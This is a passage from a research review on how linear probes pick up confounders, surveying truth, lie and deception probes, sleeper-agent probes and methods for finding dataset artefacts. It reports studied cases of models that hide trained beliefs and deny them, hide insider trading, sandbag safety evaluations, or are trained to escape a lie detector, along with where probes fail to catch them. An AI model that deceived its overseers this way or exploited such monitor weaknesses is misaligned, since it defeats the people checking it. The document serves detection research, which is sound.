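The probe follows the feature with the longer vector, and its margin is the difference between the squared lengths. In the earlier example, this difference is 1² − 3² = −8, which matches the mean score found there for the reversed confounder. The derivation assumes that the two shifts add. In the experiments, which used mean-pooled activations, a feature's strength closely tracked the measured difference between the average activations with and without it.

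The strongest features included the language of the text and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A probe trained on lies in one style and honest statements in another is therefore likely to learn the style. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking was almost the same in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters. It changed more between layers. Language became much weaker in the middle layers, but lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom throughout.

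Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outlandish lie, shifted the probes' scores by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one of the 663 pairs. This is evidence against the explanation that lying lost to leetspeak because mean pooling diluted it. Leetspeak changes every word, whereas a text counted as lying if it contained a single false claim. Naming the intended feature in an instruction before the text also barely affected the probes.

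These experiments used perfectly correlated features, which is an extreme case. An AI system did much of the work. The researcher who wrote it up was about 80% confident in the overall picture but thought at least one of the many conclusions was probably wrong.

### Probes trained without the target

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to find out how much of a probe's accuracy can come from correlated features alone. They deliberately built misaligned probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, the image classifier mentioned earlier. For horses, the procedure was:

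1. Train an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Apply it to other images without a horse and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of them with a horse.

The second probe was trained without any images of horses. Averaged over all the objects, probes trained this way were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

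The small gap in accuracy shows that a probe can score well without any examples of the target. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary probes relied on the background, because a false positive for "horse" could be a cow, which has similar legs and a similar coat as well as the same pasture behind it. The ordinary probe also selected the second probe's training images, so the second probe partly copies the ordinary probe's direction even if that direction is poor.

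A test with altered images avoids this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the accuof ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, only slightly better than guessing. The accuracy of probes they had trained to match an outline of the object fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasting an object onto a new background may make it harder to recognise for other reasons, which could explain some of the drop. But maps of the evidence used by the ordinary probes also suggest that they relied on the background, since on average only 16% of the positive evidence came from the area of the object. The probe for "car" responded to roads, and the one for "building" often used the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

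More training data improved the logistic-regression probes but not the difference-of-means probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception hardly changes the average. Similarly, in the two-feature example, making 5% of the data counterexamples reduced the difference-of-means weight only from 3 to 2.7.

### Unsupervised probes

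Labels can at least rule out features that are unrelated to the target. Unsupervised probes don't have this protection. Burns and colleagues designed one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), to find out what a model knows when nobody can supply reliable labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It normalises the activations of the two groups separately, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word. Training then minimises this loss, summed over all questions:

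```
L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²
```

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises the probe for outputting 0.5 for both. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than knowledge would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, although h has nothing to do with truth. They also prove that, with a slightly corrected loss, for any CCS probe and any other way of classifying the questions, there is a probe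 with the same loss that classifies them that way. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to learn knowledge rather than something else, though the proofs don't show that training will find such a probe or that a linear probe could compute h from real activations.

Farquhar and colleagues made two texts from each film review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative", and ended both with the same random word, "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance. Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, predicted the random word accurately, and CCS predicted it perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points. Since both texts in a pair ended with the same word, a CCS probe could predict it only if the model represented the combination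 of word and label.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, who was right or wrong at random. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the label repeated the word "positive" or "negative" from her opinion, rather than a representation of what Alice believes.

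In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, but did not give her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while PCA and k-means usually predicted the correct one. When the distracting feature is less obvious, whether a probe fails depends on the method and the initialization.

Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well on the same activations throughout, so the activations contained information about the right answer. A random word unrelated to the labels doesn't help a supervised probe predict them, but an unsupervised probe can learn to detect that word just because it causes a large difference in the activations.

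Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, found a similar weakness with arithmetic. They fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. CCS trained only on Alice's easy problems had an AUROC of 0.71 for the true answers to Bob's hard problems. Training on a mixture of both characters' problems, including hard ones, reduced this to 0.53 and reduced the AUROC of a PCA-based method from 0.69 to 0.57. The mixture contains more features that an unsupervised probe can learn instead of truth, but these scores do not identify which one it learned. A supervised difference-of-means probe trained on Alice's easy problems scored 0.81.

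### When the model has learned the correlation

A dataset artefact lies in the probe's training examples, and the model may still represent the target property well enough for a better probe to find it. A spurious correlation can also lie in the probed model. For example, a language model may have learned from its training texts that people with surnames ending in "-kov" usually come from Russia. If asked where an unfamiliar Mr Petkov was born, it may confidently name a Russian city.

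Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this effect under controlled conditions. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers compared several ways of detecting hallucinated answers, including a linear probe on the layer that worked best in training. Some methods did well at ρ = 0 but got much worse as ρ increased, and most no longer worked well at 0.9. The same happened in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, after further training on such profiles.

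At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right for about nine in ten people the model has never read about. The surname is equally strong evidence in all ten cases, so the model's activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the wrong guess from the right ones. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that models which generalise well will be confident in such cases. That argument covers detectors that rely on the model's confidence, so the evidence about probes comes from the experiments.

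Researchers can't set ρ in real models, so Wang and colleagues took questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and measured how often the names in each question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the detectors, including linear probes, got worse as this overlap increased. For the answers with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing. Overlap is only a rough substitute for a spurious correlation, because questions about names that often appear together may differ in other ways.

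A correlation in the probe's training data requires a different response from one that the model itself relies on. Suppose that in the probe's training data, everyone the model knows has a surname ending in "-kov", and nobody else does. The probe will probably learn the surname, and the researcher can correct this by making such surnames equally common in both groups. But if the model itself uses surnames to guess whether it knows someone, balancing the probe's data will not create a signal that the model never computed.

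A new probe trained on balanced examples can help tell the two cases apart. If it works well on held-out people, the model had the information and the old probe failed because of its training data. If it fails, the model may lack the information, or the probe may be too weak or on the wrong layer. If the model does lack the information, an operator has to check the answer against an outside source, such as a database.

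## What happened with probes for truth and lies

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. A lie probe predicts whether the model believes the opposite of what it states, and a deception probe predicts whether it is trying to mislead someone. Since 2023, researchers have reported high accuracy for all three, but others later found simple changes to the test that made the probes fail.

### True statements and the word "not"

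In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained the three-layer MLP described earlier on the activations of models reading true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general facts. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) largely reproduced the results on Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, with the best accuracy in the middle layers. It also reproduced three baselines, the best of which asked the model whether each statement was true instead of probing its hidden activations.

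In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this probe and CCS, the unsupervised method discussed earlier, and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for example, failed on statements containing "not".

Suppose, for example, that an activation has one number for truth (+1 or −1) and another for whether the city and country in a statement belong together (+2 or −2). In affirmative statements the two numbers always have the same sign, so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these gets weights proportional to (1, 2). In negated statements they always have opposite signs. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the association averages out and the weights become proportional to (1, 0).

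| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

Marks and Tegmark addressed this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* by writing a negated version of each statement about cities and Spanish words, and training some of their probes on both versions. Negation also helps to separate truth from likelihood. For affirmative statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the statement. For the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The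 city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. A probe that only measured how likely a text is would therefore do badly on the negated set.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then applied them to lies told by the model.

Bao and colleagues suspect that transfer to negated statements depends more on the probed model than on the probe. Marks and Tegmark's plots of activations give this some support. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, both separated along the same direction. The layer also matters, because in the smaller model the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular further on,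 and aligned in later layers. Bao and colleagues' criterion for successful transfer is lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements meets it.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a post on about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, trained each probe on one of 18 datasets and tested it on the others. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. One of the two researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* commented on the post that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements to the training data mostly helped with other negated statements and usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse.

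The post's measure makes weak probes look better than they are. If the best probe for a yes-or-no dataset is 70% accurate, guessing, which is 50% accurate, already recovers 71% of that accuracy.

### Detecting deception in more realistic scenarios

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether simple training data could produce a probe for strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained logistic-regression probes on two kinds of data. One used the common pair of honest and deceptive instructions discussed earlier, and the other consisted of answers in short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

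Researchers then tested the probes on more complicated behaviour, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to give a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

The probe responded far less to this unrelated chat, which suggested to the researchers that it may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the text is deceptive. If so, the rate would be higher than 1% for honest conversations about fraud or insider trading. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well as the probe, although the researchers had spent more effort on improving the probe. They concluded that the probe did not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

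Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores each response by averaging over its tokens, so 1% of these averages should exceed the threshold. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the chat responses and set the threshold so that 1% of the token scores exceeded it. This gives longer responses more weight, so the share of responses above the threshold need not be 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the mistake, the detection rate on the role-play test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

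Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probe, mentioned at the start, needed much less training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 with a single training pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

To check this result, MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built the probe, applied the same method to Claude 2 without the backdoor training. It did not separate the prompts, so the result depended on something the training had added. But the choice of question hardly mattered. Pairs based on unrelated questions with an obvious right answer reached up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle of the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

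The researchers suspect that inserting the backdoor at least partly caused this large difference, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

### When the model plays a character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, tests earlier probes on models playing someone with false beliefs. It uses 15 personas. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The system prompt names the persona but does not tell the model what to answer.

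The researchers asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which the persona's belief conflicts with the facts. Each model answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as the persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. The final set includes only questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly as the persona. One of the researchers checked all of them by hand.

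A probe can label every answer in this dataset from the system prompt alone, because every false answer comes with a persona and every true one with the ordinary assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version with both answers under the persona's prompt. There, a probe has to distinguish the flat-earther's "The Earth is flat" from the assistant's "The Earth is round" when both follow the instruction to be a flat-earther.

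#### Three ways to oppose truth

They also wrote three smaller datasets in which truth runs against something that normally goes with it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and the model's earlier answers are mostly wrong. By the last question, the model considers the wrong answer more likely in every example.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt allows the answer to agree or disagree with this belief.
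- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an integer in square brackets. To the question "What is 7+6?", the correct answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the wrong answer "[11]" follows it.

The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positives.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
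| True and false statements, with negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
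| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes appear to work well when honest and dishonest answers follow separate prompts. When the answers share a prompt, the score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "Did you lie?", falls from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the probe trained on DolusChat hardly changes. In DolusChat, Cundy and Gleave's dataset of almost 130,000 responses, the honest and dishonest answers follow the same system and user prompts, so the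 probe could not have learned to read the label from the prompt.

All but one of the earlier probes score below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception, "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956 but still fails, because it ranks answers in the wrong order when the prompts are separate, scoring 0.196. Reversing its sign would raise that score to 0.804 but lower its compliance score to 0.044.

These probes seem to respond to which answer fits the prompt. They fail under the shared prompt, where the researchers attributed the assistant's answer to the persona. To check whether this mismatch explained the failure, the researchers also placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is out of place. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the instruction probe 0.819.

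#### The new probe

The new probe is trained on the chat version of the data from Marks and Tegmark and from Bürger and colleagues, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest. In these added examples, the honest answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction, so neither likelihood nor compliance can predict the label across the whole training set.

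Part of the improvement over the original truth probe came from changing where the probe reads activations, which has nothing to do with confounders. Moving from the last word of the statement to the marker at the end of the model's turn raised the AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. The chat format changed it little, and the forced wrong answers raised it to 0.975. On the compliance test, the forced answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

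Von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data against those confounders. The score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because in both the forced questions and the shared-prompt test, a system prompt leads the model towards a false answer and the true answer goes against the prompt. A test that other researchers designed around a different confounder would show more about how general the probe is.

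Removing known confounders may not be enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 on the personas with separate prompts, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. Something other than the three tested confounders must be able to reverse its ranking. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on the personas in every model and both prompt versions, but it did worse on some characters, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt.

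### Deciding what the model believes

Whether 0.171 is a failure depends on whether a lie is judged against the model's beliefs or those of the character it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie relative to the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user receives the same false information whatever happens inside the model.

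If lying were defined relative to the character's beliefs instead, all the labels in the shared-prompt test would flip and the AUROC would become 0.829. A model playing a flat-earther could reasonably answer from the character's point of view when asked whether it has just lied. The probe's perfect score on the persona-belief test is only weak evidence against this explanation, because that prompt just describes the character's opinion, which the model can ignore.

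Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This often works with animals because we can guess what they want. For example, a dog's behaviour near unattended food is some evidence of whether it thinks anyone is watching. Attributing beliefs to a language model is harder because we are also unsure of its goals, and in a conversation it only produces text. If it asserts one thing and later the opposite, there may be no other action from which we could infer which it believes.

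Asking more questions doesn't settle whether a model is lying, since a model keeping up a lie would lie in those answers too. The researcher has to infer the model's belief from another context, and the change of context may have changed the belief.

Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether the prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark, looked like ones they would meet in real use. Newer and larger models mostly described them as implausible. Asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, which casts the model as a trading bot with an elaborate persona. A probe that detects lies told in a role very well may still miss a model that deceives its actual user. The question about realism may itself have made the models more suspicious,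 so the experiment does not show how they interpreted the prompts while playing the role.

Wrong labels can also come from the questions themselves. One dataset in Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, asks about dangerous topics such as biological weapons. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is worded harmlessly. Cooney and colleagues checked the questions with a model that does not refuse such topics, and it flagged 20% of the official answers as incorrect. Their spot checks by hand suggested a similarly high error rate. Even when the official answer is right, the model's motive for giving a wrong one can be unclear. In an earlier version of this test, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 choose a wrong answer and then say it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive.

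#### Is a lie detector enough?

One response is to probe for statements the model believes to be false instead of for deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues see some promise in this, because a strategically deceptive model would at some point have to make such a statement, for instance when questioned afterwards. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that a model can deceive without lying. In experiments with three open models, some reliably did so by making misleading statements that were not false. A truth probe could classify such a statement correctly and still give no warning. Follow-up questions might force the model to lie outright, but only if someone asks the right ones.

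*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defends describing models as having beliefs by citing evidence that their answers are consistent. It treats an answer as a belief if the model gives it across several related questions, and larger models pass this check more often. This is a reasonable test of what a model believes in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't address Smith and colleagues' concern that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may have changed its belief.

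Even with perfect labels, a probe might not work. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that looks up all its responses in an enormous table. Some of the responses might count as deceptive, but nothing in the table's workings would distinguish them from the rest. More realistically, a model might deceive in different ways in different situations, with no internal feature common to all of them. Smith and colleagues claim only that researchers currently have no good way to find out whether probes trained on simple lies will fail on strategic deception.

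### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build such a test. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models, each with a hidden belief or habit that it denies when asked. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine forms and explains in its written reasoning that it chose them because of the user's sex. When asked directly, it writes in its reasoning that it should hide the user's gender, then answers that it has no information about it.

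To ensure that these answers were lies, the researchers kept only those where the model stated the hidden belief in its reasoning. They also tested whether the belief affected behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Among the models with a secret about gender, the older Qwen model acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to believe the user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real beliefs in most of the seven families of such models they reviewed, so both good and bad results from earlier tests are hard to interpret.

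The table compares medians for lies the model was prompted to tell and lies from the trained models. The last detector uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the answer, rather than activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
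| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the instruction probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, so its threshold must be in the wrong place for these models. The researchers had set it so that 1% of ordinary chat responses scored above it.

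To find out why the probes did worse, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen models the gender secret in a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that it did worse on the trained models because of the fine-tuning. The instruction probe was near chance even with the prompt, so it seems to miss this kind of lie.

A language model that read both the written reasoning and the answer did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favours this detector. Cooney and colleagues recognise a circularity in any such test. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it states, researchers have to detect the lie by some method, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect, which may include those an operator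 would most want to catch.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. But on GLM 5.1, one of the larger models, the best detector that did not read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 after extensive tuning. Cooney and colleagues consider this too low to support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal" with 95% confidence, but they think a probe could still be useful as one source of evidence in a wider investigation.

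To be useful for detecting lies, a probe has to add something to simpler methods. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included models fine-tuned to lie. The best method, asking the same question of a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

None of these tests involved a model trained to escape the detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was, and the paper's own method of reading hidden knowledge failed on that model.

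## Finding and removing dataset artefacts

A probe that has learned an artefact does just as well on held-out examples that contain the same artefact. Researchers need a comparison in which the artefact no longer predicts the label to find it. A careful team starts with checks that need no new data, then moves on to ones that take more work.

### A classifier that sees only the text

The easiest check is to train a text classifier on the probe's examples, using the same train-test split. Its input can be surface features such as length and punctuation, or word counts, often with TF-IDF weighting, which reduces the influence of words that occur in most texts. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the probe detects anything beyond wording or format.

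Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, reached 84% to 100%, and more than 95% in most cases. Wording alone was therefore enough to predict nearly all the labels, but this does not prove that the probes relied on it. A request for help with a bomb usually contains the word "bomb", so a classifier that uses only wording would score well even if the probe recognised harm perfectly.

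Word counts miss differences in format. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) studied classifiers trained on text rather than activations, but the same problem can affect a probe's dataset. They fitted a logistic regression to 27 features that don't depend on which words occur, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks. On three collections of human and machine-written arXiv abstracts, the regression had an F1 score (averaged over the two classes) of 0.951 to 0.997, compared with 0.880 to 0.917 for TF-IDF. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the generated ones were mostly a single block. In one collection, checking for a double space was 99% accurate. Some tokenizers discard extra whitespace, which keeps this cue out of the model's activations.

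A probe can also outperform baselines that use only the text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, probed five models for whether a step in a written solution to a maths problem is needed to reach the answer. An MLP on the step's activations from all layers was 80% to 84% accurate on balanced data. The same kind of classifier did worse on TF-IDF features of the step, and so did ModernBERT, a text encoder fine-tuned for the task, even when it was also given the preceding steps. A regression on surface features, including the step's position, its length and how many numbers it contains, beat guessing but did substantially worse than the probe.

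Much of the probe's advantage comes from context. When the models processed each step without the problem or the earlier steps, accuracy on the larger dataset fell to between 57% and 73%. Nikankin and colleagues report the best accuracy over 30 passes through the training data, and they split the data by step, so steps from one solution can appear on both sides of the split. Both choices probably inflate the reported accuracy, but they would also inflate the accuracy of a text baseline trained the same way.

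A text baseline's low score can be misleading if the baseline is given less text than the model. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave Gemma 3 models factual questions with a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. Probes on the last token of the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four model sizes. A TF-IDF classifier scored only 0.48 to 0.56, judging by the gaps Kumar reports. But this classifier wasn't given the system prompts, which differed between the two classes. With them, it could have reached 1.0 by finding a single word. A fair text baseline should be given everything the model has read up to the token the probe uses.

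### The highest-scoring errors

The next check is to sort the harmless held-out texts by probe score and read the top fifty or so, then do the same with the lowest-scoring harmful texts. A word, format or topic that many of them share is a candidate confounder. Counting how often the candidate also occurs in low-scoring harmless texts helps rule out chance patterns, which are easy to see in fifty texts. Editing the candidate out of a few texts then shows whether their scores change.

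Reading a probe's errors takes little time, but there have to be errors to read. A probe with 99.5% accuracy makes only two on 400 test texts. If every harmful request in the data is a terse command and no harmless one is, the probe can rely entirely on terseness and make no errors. Researchers can instead look for false alarms in ordinary traffic, or test the probe on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues used the safe questions from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", and their probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

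### A dataset from another source

Testing on a dataset that other people collected changes many possible confounders at once, including ones the team hasn't thought of. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two collections, then tested them on three new datasets. The table gives the percentage of texts the probes classified correctly.

| Probed model | Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
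|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Each new dataset contains only one class, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop, but it can't explain the last row. That probe flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests, so the flagged Dolly prompts all scored higher than every harmful request. Any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench request would also flag those Dolly prompts.

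Poor transfer alone does not show that a probe has learned an artefact, because the new source may differ in the kind of harm it contains as well as in wording. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers by 8 to 16 points. Fomin found that features specific to one dataset did not account for the gap. In Kumar's experiments, the 27B probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Retraining probes at the layer that suited the test dataset did not improve transfer on average, so the choice of layer was probably not the main cause. The probe may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned only one kind of deception.

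### Style changes that keep the label

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one property of the test texts while keeping the label the same. Kumar added a style instruction to the honest and deceptive system prompts, such as "answer like a pirate", "like a five-year-old" or "like a robot". Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B.

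The figure for the largest model depends heavily on the layer. In a later experiment, Kumar chose layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained on the same unstyled data averaged 0.92 over the eight styles. The first set of results is therefore poor evidence that deception probes are more fragile in larger models.

Style changes can also alter the label by accident. A sarcastic honest answer may be literally false, so someone has to check a sample of the new texts. And a score may change simply because any edit disturbs the classifier. Voznyuk and Grabovoy control for this with a placebo edit. They re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts to look like human ones, and as the placebo they re-wrapped the same abstracts to look like other machine-written ones. A program checked that neither edit changed a word. They then computed:

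```
reliance = share of correct decisions that the edit reverses
           − share of correct decisions that the placebo reverses
```

For one widely used public detector, reliance was between 42% and 58% on the arXiv collections. In a collection of paper introductions, the artefact was reversed, with line breaks in some of the machine texts but none of the human ones. Reliance there was −34%, as expected if line breaks make the detector more likely to classify a text as human. Paraphrases can serve the same purpose when testing a probe. One version moves the text towards the style of the other class, and the placebo rewords it in the style of its own class.

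### Reversing the suspected confounder

The most direct way to test whether a probe relies on a suspected confounder is to evaluate it on a dataset where the confounder predicts the wrong label. If AUROC falls below 0.5, the probe relies on the confounder more than on the target. A smaller fall suggests that it relies on both. If AUROC does not change, the probe probably does not rely on this confounder, although it may rely on another.

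Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes recognised the phrasing of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca and AdvBench classified 99.5% of the original examples correctly, but flagged 79% of the innocent rewrites of AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded those rewrites in a different form, the probe flagged only 4%. Across three models and two datasets, the probes flagged 64% to 79% of the rewrites and at most 17% of the reworded versions.

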